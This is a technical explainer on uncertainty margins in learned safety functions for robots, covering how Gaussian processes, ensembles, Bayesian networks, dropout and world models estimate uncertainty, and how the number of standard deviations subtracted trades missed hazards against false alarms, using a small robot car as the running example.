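# Labelling unfamiliar states as unsafe: uncertainty margins in learned safety functions

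## What a learned safety function does, and why it calls unfamiliar states unsafe

A learned safety function is a model, usually a neural network, that takes a state of a machine, or an action the machine might take next, and returns a number for how safe it is, called the safety score. Higher is safer, and a state that scores below a chosen safety threshold h, usually 0 by convention, counts as unsafe. Engineers use learned functions when they cannot write the rule by hand. Spilling the contents of a bag, for example, is harder to define in a formula than hitting a wall, but people can sort camera images of bags into spilled and not spilled, and a network can learn from the sorted images.

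The score for a state unlike any in the training data, known as an out-of-distribution state, is an extrapolation and may be wrong. A common remedy is to label a state unsafe unless its score exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. Many unfamiliar states are harmless, so this method also labels some safe states unsafe.

The running example is a small robot car. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses it as a benchmark because the exact answer is available for comparison. The car moves at a steady 1 m/s, can only steer, and must stay out of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its exact score is x² + y² − 0.25, where x and y give its position in metres from the obstacle's centre. The score is 0 at the obstacle's edge and negative inside.

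A safety function can be a classifier or a value function. A classifier indicates whether a state is already a failure, as the formula above does for the car. A value function indicates whether failure can still be avoided, by giving the worst score the car will meet if it steers as well as it can. The two can disagree. Suppose the car is 0.6 m from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it. The classifier's score is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so the car has not failed. But the car can turn at most 1.25 radians per second, which at 1 m/s means a circle of radius 0.8 m, and even its sharpest turn takes it within 0.2 m of the centre. The value function therefore gives 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. To miss the obstacle from a head-on approach, the car has to start turning about 1.03 m from the centre.

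A safety filter uses the score to check each action that the main controller proposes. It lets the action through if the score is high enough, and otherwise hands over to a fallback controller, which for many vehicles just brakes. Its mistakes are either false alarms, where it labels a safe state or action unsafe, or missed hazards, where it labels an unsafe one safe. These terms are clearer than the usual "false positive" and "false negative", because papers differ on what counts as positive. In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) use "false positive" for a predicted collision that never happens. When evaluating their safety function in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use it for an unsafe state labelled safe.

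### Scores far from the training data

A learned function can be very accurate near its training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 random drives and report an F1 score of 0.984 (a measure that combines false positives and false negatives, where 1 is perfect). But each drive ended when the car left a square 2 m on a side, so training did not determine the function's safety score outside that square. They note that any assurance holds only with respect to the training data.

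A network's output on inputs outside its training data depends on how it is built. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line function in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the slope at the edge of the data continues forever. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with a network fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Past 3, it follows roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. They stress that the network performs the same operation on and off its data, so the output doesn't show whether an input lies outside the data.

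The car's score has the same squared shape. Suppose a network reads the car's position directly and has learned the score well up to 1 m from the centre, where the score is 0.75 and rises by 2 per metre. A second obstacle, absent from the training data, sits 3 m from the centre. The network continues the line at the same slope and scores the middle of that obstacle at 0.75 + 2 × 2 = 4.75, over six times the score at the edge of the data, because it has only learned that scores rise with distance from the first obstacle.

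*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves outward along almost any direction. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each class's output changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing. The softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, converts this growing gap into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 2 means 88% confidence, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. Which class leads depends on the slopes in that last region, which need not have anything to do with what the input actually is.

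The distance at which a classifier becomes overconfident can be quite small. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, about 99% still got more than 95% confidence. They also point out that a cut-off on the classifier's own confidence cannot catch such inputs, because that confidence is wrongly high. A rule for unfamiliar states therefore needs a separate measure of uncertainty.

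Some networks' outputs do not become extreme on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images, their outputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network, keeps the expected output bounded for every input.

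This is evidence against the claim that networks are always wildly overconfident away from their training data, but a safety function can still label unfamiliar states safe. Most robot data shows things going well. When Seo and colleagues recorded an arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, 90 of their 720 recordings were failures. If one state in eight is labelled −1 and the rest +1, the best constant guess under squared error is 0.75, which is well above a threshold of 0. A network whose output drifts to that constant on unfamiliar states therefore labels them all safe. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible middling output more dangerous in some respects than an absurd one, because it raises less suspicion.

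### The lower-bound label

The remedy needs a second number beside the score, a standard deviation that estimates how far off the score might be. Engineers can get one, for example, by measuring the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Ideally it reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system or its measurements, such as wheels that slip unpredictably even on a floor the car has crossed many times, and more data would not reduce it.

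Write μ(x) for the mean score of state x, σ(x) for its standard deviation and k for the multiplier, the number of standard deviations to subtract. The lower-bound label is then:

**label x "safe" if μ(x) − k·σ(x) ≥ h, and "unsafe" otherwise.**

With k = 3 and h = 0, three states of the car come out as follows, with scores in arbitrary units.

| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 3 sd | Label |
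|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear of the obstacle | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | safe |
| Familiar, about to hit it | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 | unsafe |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | unsafe |

The first and third states have the same mean and differ only in standard deviation, so the rule works only if the standard deviation rises in unfamiliar states. If it had stayed at 0.1, the third state would have scored 0.7 and passed as safe. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp found this failure in an early controller based on a similar rule, which added a penalty for the variance of its collision predictions. They compared two methods of estimating that variance. When the other vehicle behaved in ways absent from training, the average variance from one method rose from 0.002 to 0.003, and to 0.039 when they also withheld some observations. The variance from the other method, an ensemble of networks with randomly disabled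 units, stayed at 0.001 under the new behaviour and reached only 0.007 with observations missing.

The kind of uncertainty included in σ also matters. Seo and colleagues had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions. Their filter applies a cut-off to uncertainty, whereas the lower-bound label subtracts a margin, but both reduce failures at the risk of more false alarms, which can leave the task unfinished. A filter that ignored uncertainty let the stack fail in 30% of runs and left 1% unfinished. Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures to 20%, with 8% unfinished. A measure that also included aleatoric uncertainty cut failures to 18% but left 28% unfinished.

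### Two meanings of "unsafe"

The second and third rows of the table both end at −0.8, the second because the state is known to be hazardous and the third because it is not known to be safe. One number may be enough to decide whether to allow or block an action, but other decisions need the distinction. Suppose the car has two moves left, one into an obstacle that resembles those in its data and one onto a stretch of floor absent from that data. Any sensible driver would take the unknown floor, but a filter that has kept only the −0.8 cannot distinguish the two moves.

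The right repair also depends on why the state was labelled unsafe. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, separates novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer even in regions it has seen. Collecting more examples helps with novelty but does little where the outcome is random or the model is the wrong kind to fit the truth. An engineer who sees only "unsafe" in the log cannot tell whether to gather more data, replace the model or leave a correct refusal alone.

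Seo and colleagues keep the two meanings of "unsafe" separate when they build their filter. One set contains known failures, which a classifier has learned from labelled examples, and the other contains transitions whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. In the block task, the version with both sets failed in 20% of runs. A version trained only on successes, which had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28%. The filter acts only on the lower of the two sets' scores, so anyone who wants to know the reason for a refusal has to store both scores.

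### Why refusal is the default, and what it assumes

Labelling a state unsafe when it is probably fine looks odd until one counts the costs. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the action is a hazard, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Refusing is cheaper when

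**p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).**

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the cut-off is 1%. At p = 2%, the expected loss is 1.98 for allowing the action and 0.98 for refusing it, so the filter should refuse the action even though it is 98% likely to be harmless. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes how a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The unfamiliar state in the table has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the errors in its score follow a normal distribution, there is a 4.8% chance that the true score is below 0. This is well above the 1% cut-off, so the filter should refuse this state too.

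The argument assumes that "correct decisions cost nothing", which is true of a correct refusal only if refusing is itself safe. Refusing is more or less safe for the bank, and stopping is usually safe for a slow robot in an empty room.

Suppose instead that a car is in the middle lane of a motorway with a lorry close behind. It meets a road layout absent from its training data, the standard deviation jumps, the filter blocks the car from carrying on, and the fallback controller brakes to a halt in moving traffic. Roadworks are an obvious place to meet such a layout, and motorways are already hard for driverless cars. In November 2026 Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). With invented penalties, a miss still counts as 99, but stopping now counts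 as 50 when the road ahead was clear and 60 when it was not, since the lorry is there either way. Stopping is better only when 60p + 50(1 − p) is less than 99p, which means p above 56%. The cut-off has moved from 1% to 56% without any change in the safety function. If stopping were at least as bad as carrying on in both cases, the filter should never stop the car. Elkan describes this as one row of the cost table dominating the other.

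Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, make the assumption an explicit condition. They call a state recoverable if the fallback controller, started there, avoids failure over a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. One step of the fallback from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so refusing an action does no harm, and the system can leave the recoverable states only if the filter wrongly accepts an action. Their bound on the chance of leaving applies only to actions proposed from recoverable states. A car in a live lane whose only fallback is to brake may not be in a recoverable state, and a low rate of missed hazards then doesn't guarantee that refusing an action is safe.

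A state unfamiliar to the safety function is often one in which nobody has tested the fallback either. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, ran simulated race cars with a filter whose fallback manoeuvres all braked to a stop and whose model assumed good grip. With good grip, no filtered car crashed. When they lowered the friction without updating the filter's model, cars crashed in 10 of 60 laps at the most permissive setting and completed all 60 at the most cautious. The cautious setting's larger margin helped even though the filter's guarantee no longer held, because intervening earlier still works on a slippery track. A larger margin would not help where braking is itself dangerous, as it is for a car with a lorry close behind.

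## Choosing how to estimate the uncertainty

Gaussian processes, ensembles and Bayesian neural networks all provide the mean and standard deviation that the lower-bound label needs. Far from the data, the engineer's assumptions, sometimes made without noticing, determine both numbers and therefore the label.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown safety function as a random draw from a family of smooth functions and narrows the family down as data arrive. The engineer chooses a prior mean m, which is the score to expect before seeing any data, and a prior standard deviation s, which is how far scores might stray from m. The engineer also chooses a kernel κ, which gives the covariance between the scores of two states. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

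**κ(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)**

The length ℓ sets how far the influence of one observation reaches. Let y be the observed scores, K the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training states, κₓ the vector of kernel values between x and each training state, τ² the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the standard formulas for the mean and variance after seeing the data:

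**μ(x) = m + κₓᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)**

**σ²(x) = s² − κₓᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ κₓ**

The mean starts at m and moves towards the scores observed nearby. The variance starts at s², and nearby data reduce it. The variance formula does not include the observed scores, so for a given kernel σ depends only on where the data lie, and a surprising score does not raise it.

With one noise-free observation of 1 at the origin and ℓ = 1, s = 1 and m = 0, the formulas reduce to μ = exp(−x²/2) and σ² = 1 − exp(−x²). The table uses k = 2 and h = 0, and its last column repeats the calculation with a prior mean of 3.

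| Distance from the observation | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, m = 0 | Lower bound, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 0.37 (safe) | 0.50 (safe) |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.470 | −0.06 (unsafe) | 0.29 (safe) |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.991 | −1.85 (unsafe) | 0.75 (safe) |
| Very far | 0 | 1 | −2 (unsafe) | 1 (safe) |

With m = 0, only states within 0.47 of the observation get the safe label. That radius is proportional to ℓ, so ℓ = 3 would extend it to 1.4. Software usually chooses the ℓ that makes the training data most probable, and if that value is large, ground that the car has never crossed gets labelled safe.

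With m = 3, the lower bound never drops below about 0.17, so the rule labels every state safe on the strength of a single observation. Far from the data, κₓ goes to zero, which leaves μ = m and σ = s. The rule then labels the state unsafe only if m − k·s is below h, or equivalently if:

**k · s > m − h**

With m = 3, s = 1 and h = 0, k would have to exceed 3. If the prior mean is set at or below the threshold, any positive k satisfies the condition.

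Engineers can easily break this condition by accident. They often standardise training scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and then fit a process with prior mean 0 and prior standard deviation 1. In the original units, m is then the average score and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose safe states score +1 and failures score −1. If one state in eight is a failure, m is 0.75 and s is 0.66, so k must exceed 1.13. If one state in a hundred is a failure, m is 0.98 and s is 0.20, so k must exceed 4.9. Because failures are so rare in the second dataset, an engineer who used k = 3 there would label all distant states safe.

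Computation also limits Gaussian processes, because the exact formulas need time proportional to the cube of the number of observations and memory proportional to its square. For 10,000 states the matrix K has 100 million entries, and ten times more data would take a thousand times as long. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, add that kernels are hard to choose and that Gaussian processes use data poorly when there are many inputs. Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, saw this problem with many inputs when they trained controllers to imitate an expert pushing a sliding mass to a stop. The Gaussian process fell behind a Bayesian neural network as the number of inputs grew from 6 to 18, and it never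 worked on a task that had many inputs from the start. A Gaussian process therefore suits the small car, which has a position and a heading, but not raw camera images.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, often about five, that engineers train separately on the same task. The average of their scores serves as μ(x) and their spread as σ(x). Five networks need five times the storage of one and five times the computation to train and run, though they can run in parallel.

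Training makes each network match the data, but it doesn't force the networks to disagree anywhere else. The car's second obstacle is 2 m beyond the edge of the car's data, and a single network gave the middle of the obstacle a score of 4.75. Suppose five networks continue past the edge with slopes of 1.9, 1.95, 2, 2.05 and 2.1 per metre. Their scores at the obstacle have a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With k = 3, the lower bound is 4.28, and the filter lets the car drive into the obstacle. To stop the car, k would have to exceed 30. Greater distance from the data hardly helps, because the mean and the standard deviation grow together, and k would still have to exceed 25.

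Kang and colleagues observed that networks' outputs can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images. Ensemble members trained on the same data would probably drift to much the same constant, so their disagreement would shrink and could understate the uncertainty. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes an ensemble whose uncertainty estimate stayed low on a slippery patch where a simulated car then crashed.

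The networks usually disagree because each starts from different random weights. Some of this difference remains wherever the data do not remove it. How much remains depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and the engineer does not set it directly.

Bootstrapping also trains each network on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so the spread also reflects which examples the robot happened to record. But resampling cannot produce an example of something the robot never encountered. If every recorded state has a score of 1, so does every resampled one, and all the networks may learn to output 1 everywhere.

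*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, so that the member's score is the sum of a trained network and a network whose random weights never change. Training makes the first network cancel the second on the training data. Nothing trains it to do so elsewhere, so the random functions remain in the sum and the members differ. The spread of the random functions plays the same role as the prior standard deviation s in a Gaussian process, and much the same condition applies. At the second obstacle, with k = 3, that spread would need to be about 1.6 to bring the lower bound below 0. The paper does not settle which random functions are appropriate, so the engineer still has to choose their size.

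A safety classifier computes a raw score and converts it into a probability of being safe, with a raw score of 0 meaning 50%. An engineer can average either the raw scores or the probabilities, and the choice may change the label. Suppose five ensemble members give an unfamiliar state raw scores of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 7.9, so with k = 2 the lower bound is −0.8 and the state is labelled unsafe. As probabilities, all five lie between 0.993 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.003, so the lower bound is 0.993 and the state is labelled safe. Converting the scores this way hides the members' disagreement, especially where ReLU classifiers are most overconfident.

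Averaging raw scores can also give a misleading probability of safety. If three members give 10 and two give −2, the average is 5.2, which corresponds to a 99.5% probability of safety. The average of the five probabilities is only 65%. If each member is equally likely to be right, 65% is the correct figure, and the remaining 35% is the chance of a hazard to use when comparing the expected losses from allowing and refusing an action. It is therefore reasonable to average probabilities when estimating the chance of a hazard, and to use the spread of raw scores when measuring disagreement.

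### Bayesian neural networks and dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training updates that distribution using the data. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that the updated distribution has no exact formula because networks are non-linear, so practitioners approximate it. A common approximation gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. To score a state, the software draws several sets of weights, runs the network once with each, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the outputs.

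This requires twice the memory of an ordinary network and one pass per draw. The network that Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp used for collision avoidance carries a mean and a variance through its layers together, so it needs only one pass.

If the network uses ReLU units, each draw of weights gives a function that eventually continues in a straight line. The mean and standard deviation then both grow roughly in proportion to distance, as in the example of the five slopes. The label of a distant state depends on the ratio of the average slope to the spread of slopes, which is set by the prior over the weights and by the approximation. An engineer has to test a Bayesian neural network to find out how it labels distant states, whereas two settings determine this for a Gaussian process.

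Thakur and colleagues ran such a test on a real pendulum that a motor had to swing upright. With one weight on the pole, they trained a Bayesian network to imitate an expert, then changed the weight. The network performed worse when its standard deviation was larger, which suggests that the standard deviation can be useful on real hardware. However, it measures uncertainty about the chosen action, and an uncertain action is not always dangerous.

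Wicker and colleagues use the distribution over weights to check a whole region of states at once. Their method draws sets of weights, builds a box of similar weights around each, and verifies that every network in the box gives safe outputs across the region. The total probability of the verified boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe throughout the region. The method handled networks with millions of weights in a few minutes, which is fast enough for checks before deployment but too slow for a control loop. The guarantee applies to the approximate distribution, so if that distribution is too narrow far from the data, the certified probability can be high even when the region is dangerous.

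Dropout sampling is a cheap approximation. Dropout switches off random units during training, and here the engineer leaves it on afterwards, runs the same network repeatedly and takes the mean and spread of the outputs. It needs no change to training for the many networks that already use dropout. But consider a single layer that adds up inputs aᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢ. If dropout disables each input with probability q and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged, the variance of the output is:

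**q / (1 − q) · Σ wᵢ²aᵢ²**

The spread of predictions under dropout depends on the dropout rate, the weights and the size of the inputs. It has no term for how much training data lies near the state, so it may or may not rise on unfamiliar states.

In Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp's comparison, the dropout ensemble combined five networks with 20 passes each, so every prediction took 100 passes, against one for the Bayesian network. The spread of the ensemble's predictions was also far too small for its errors. On familiar behaviour, the average log-likelihood, which measures how probable the true outcomes were under the predictions, was 0.685 for the Bayesian network and about −210,000 for the dropout ensemble. Both methods used networks of 16 units on one simulated task, and Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp had proposed the Bayesian network themselves, so the gap may be a different size in other systems.

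### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if each member predicts both a mean score and a variance. The law of total variance splits the total into two parts:

**total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means**

An ensemble's uncertainty has two parts. The aleatoric part is the randomness that each member predicts would remain even if that member were an accurate model. The epistemic part is how much the members' predictions differ. The same split works for a Bayesian neural network, with each sample of the weights treated as a member.

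Suppose four networks each score two states. On a slippery floor that the car has crossed many times, their means are 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, and each predicts a variance of 0.35. On an unfamiliar floor, their means are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and each predicts a variance of 0.11.

| State | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Bound with total sd | Bound with epistemic sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
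| Familiar, slippery | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.8 | 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.8 | 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 |

A rule that uses the total labels both states unsafe, while one that uses only the epistemic part accepts the slippery floor.

Whether to leave out the aleatoric part depends on where the randomness comes from. If it is noise in the instrument that measured the training scores, it doesn't endanger the car, and including it causes false alarms. If the wheels really do slip, the true score on the slippery floor falls below 0 about 4.8% of the time, and a margin without the aleatoric part doesn't guard against this. The method then has to account for slipping elsewhere, for example by training the safety function on a low percentile of the outcomes instead of their average. Keeping aleatoric uncertainty in the margin can leave more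 runs unfinished, as it did with Seo and colleagues' block-pulling arm.

The split also depends on the members' predicted variances being right. Far from the data, these are extrapolations too.

### Measuring distance from the data

Density estimates are a more direct measure of how much a state differs from the training data. The simplest is the distance from the state to the nearest recorded states. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the state is from the average of the data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Random network distillation trains one network to match the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, and treats a large error as a sign that the state is new.

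Methods that measure distance from the training data do not depend on disagreement between several networks, and most need little computation. However, they do not give a mean or standard deviation for the safety score, so the engineer must either set a separate cut-off or decide how to convert distance into units of the score. Distance can also mislead, because a state far from the data may be predictable, such as an empty car park twice the usual size, and a hazard can lie very close to the data when a few centimetres separate a clear path from a collision.

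Distances between raw images mostly reflect lighting and background, so engineers usually measure distance between a network's internal features instead. If training did not require the network to represent some property, two states that differ only in that property can have the same features and a distance of zero. Many distance measures also use only the state, so they don't detect an untried action in a familiar state.

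### Uncertainty in world models

Robots that rely on cameras often use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next, usually in a compressed representation called the latent. A safety filter can use the world model to score predicted futures, but it then needs an uncertainty estimate for every predicted step.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the errors in such imagined futures. The researchers trained the type of world model found in the widely used Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent. From each run, they took the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and had the world model generate ten 50-step futures from each state. A decoder turned the imagined latents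 into body positions. The researchers then replayed the same actions in the simulator to find the actual positions.

The error in body position grew steadily from both kinds of start, but the disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined futures drift towards latents that the training data cover well, whether or not the real robot would end up there. The imagined futures also had higher predicted reward than the robot received in the simulator. When an ensemble worked directly on a similar robot's physical state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty rose.

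This can make a safety filter wrongly change a label from unsafe to safe. With k = 3, an unfamiliar state with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a lower bound of −0.8, so the filter labels it unsafe. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 a few imagined steps later and the mean stays the same, the bound rises to 0.7 and the label changes to safe, although the prediction is now further from the truth.

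Some of the fall was to be expected, because the researchers had picked those starts for their high disagreement. That does not explain why errors grew from familiar starts without any rise in uncertainty. The evidence for the attractor itself is weaker, since it comes from plots of the latents in two dimensions, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation and not a definitive finding. When the model received a real observation at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore seems most trustworthy one step after a real observation. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, report a related loss in a driving simulator, from a single training run. A classifier that looked for obstacles in the latent scored 0.85 on AUROC after real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. (AUROC is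 the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 427 hours of video from 200 simulated tasks and sorted its failures into three types. First, the model may reconstruct a scene wrongly before predicting anything, for instance by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. Second, its predictions may fail to reflect the robot's actions. Third, the predicted future may be physically impossible, as when a ball jumps back into play after a goal.

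They then tested three warning signals that need no extra networks. One decodes the predicted latent into an image, encodes it again and measures the change. Another measures how much the prediction moves during the last steps of its computation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. They divided all three by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes inflate them. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, the rank correlation between each signal and prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.80.

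The comparison with simpler measures is less one-sided. For detecting ignored actions, the three signals had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, against 0.81 for distance to the nearest training data and 0.80 for scene motion alone. For detecting departures from reality, the signals had 0.92 to 0.94, distance had 0.73, and scene motion alone had 0.93, so much of the signals' performance on this task could come from detecting motion. The spread across noise seeds comes from a single model with fixed weights, so it would be aleatoric under the law of total variance, though Hansen and Wang call it epistemic. The difference may not matter in a simulator with little randomness, but on a real robot the signal would mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

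Hansen and Wang trace all three failures to gaps in the data, and the remedies they tested in simulation support this. Sampling the training data evenly across tasks, so that long tasks did not dominate, improved all three signals and the predictions. On ten new tasks, planning with the model scored an average of 0.28 out of 1. The score rose to 0.33 with 50 extra recordings per task, chosen because the first signal was high, compared with 0.36 for recordings from experts or human players.

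These results are consistent with those of Berger and colleagues, because a signal can rank thousands of sequences correctly by difficulty without rising as errors accumulate within a single sequence. The correlation of 0.80 also comes from tasks in the training set, which are an easier test than unfamiliar situations.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They trained four world models in a maze, opened a door that had been shut during training, and checked whether uncertainty measures rose in the new room. Most fell. An ensemble of separately trained Dreamer models had an AUROC of 0.21, meaning that its uncertainty was usually lower in the new room than in the old ones, perhaps because the room's walls looked the same. In another test, they fed random actions into imagined futures. For one model on a walking task, the uncertainty from 20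 dropout passes dropped to 5% of its normal level.

Wen and colleagues' own measure scored between 0.77 and 0.96 in the maze. It estimates an amount of evidence S for each prediction and computes doubt as 2 / (2 + S), so no evidence gives a doubt of 1 and 198 units give 0.01. By this measure, a standard Dreamer model in effect assigns 198 units to every prediction, familiar or not. Wen and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls S towards zero unless the data support a higher value. The penalty acts only on training data, so they observed doubt rising elsewhere but nothing guarantees that it will. They also ran the competing methods themselves, so the comparison was not independent, but the ensemble's failure fits what Berger and colleagues found with a different test.

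### Comparing the estimators

For a system with a few state variables and a few thousand observations, such as the car, a Gaussian process with its prior mean at or below the threshold is the easiest method to trust, because its formula shows what happens far from the data. For images, a sensible starting point is an ensemble with fixed random functions, applied one step after a real observation, with a distance measure as a second check. Any method is worth testing on states known to be absent from the data, to check that k·σ exceeds μ − h there.

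| Estimator | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Cost | Far from the data | How it can miss a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Exact formulas | Time grows with the cube of the data, memory with the square | Returns to the prior mean and prior standard deviation | Prior mean too high, or length too long |
| Ensemble | Average and spread of several networks | One full network per member | Depends on how the members extrapolate | Members extrapolate alike |
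| Ensemble with fixed random functions | Average and spread of several networks | As above, plus one untrained network per member | Spread of the random functions remains | Random functions too small |
| Bayesian neural network | Average and spread over the weight distribution | About twice the memory, and one or more passes | Depends on the weight prior and the approximation | Weight distribution too narrow |
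| Dropout sampling | Average and spread over passes with random units off | One network, often 20 or more passes | May rise, stay flat or fall | Spread does not reflect the amount of data |
| Density or distance | Neither; gives a measure of unfamiliarity | Usually low | Rises with distance in the chosen features | Features leave out what is new |

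## Choosing how many standard deviations to subtract

Engineers often subtract 2 or 3 standard deviations by habit. The protection this gives depends on the distribution of the errors, the number of states that must be labelled correctly, and the accuracy of the standard deviation. For example, if the errors are independent and Gaussian with zero mean, and the standard deviation is accurate, subtracting 3 standard deviations leaves a 0.135% chance that the error at a single state exceeds the margin in the unsafe direction, but a 74% chance that this happens in at least one of 1,000 states.

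### The chance of error at one state

If the true score of a state is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that it lies below μ − k·σ is 2.3% at k = 2 and 0.135% at k = 3. These figures depend on the normal distribution's thin tails, and a network's errors far from its training data may not have such thin tails.

Cantelli's inequality makes no assumption about shape. As long as the mean and variance are correct, the chance that the true score is at or below μ − k·σ is at most:

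**1 / (1 + k²)**

This limit is 20% at k = 2 and 10% at k = 3, and errors can reach it. The unfamiliar state in the running example had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its lower bound at k = 3 was −0.8. If its true score is 1.2 with probability 90% and −0.8 with probability 10%, the mean and standard deviation are the same, and the true score equals the lower bound 10% of the time. Lopsided errors like these are plausible in unfamiliar states, because a new stretch of floor is usually fine but occasionally has a hole in it. If the engineer assumes that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality lowers the limits to 8.9% at k = 2 and 4.4% at k = 3.

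The same calculation can give k from a tolerable chance of a hazard. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%, which requires k = 2.3 if errors are normal and k = 9.9 under Cantelli's inequality. For the car on the motorway, where braking was nearly as bad as a crash, the cut-off was 56%. If errors are normal, k is then −0.16, so the rule should add 0.16 standard deviations to the mean.

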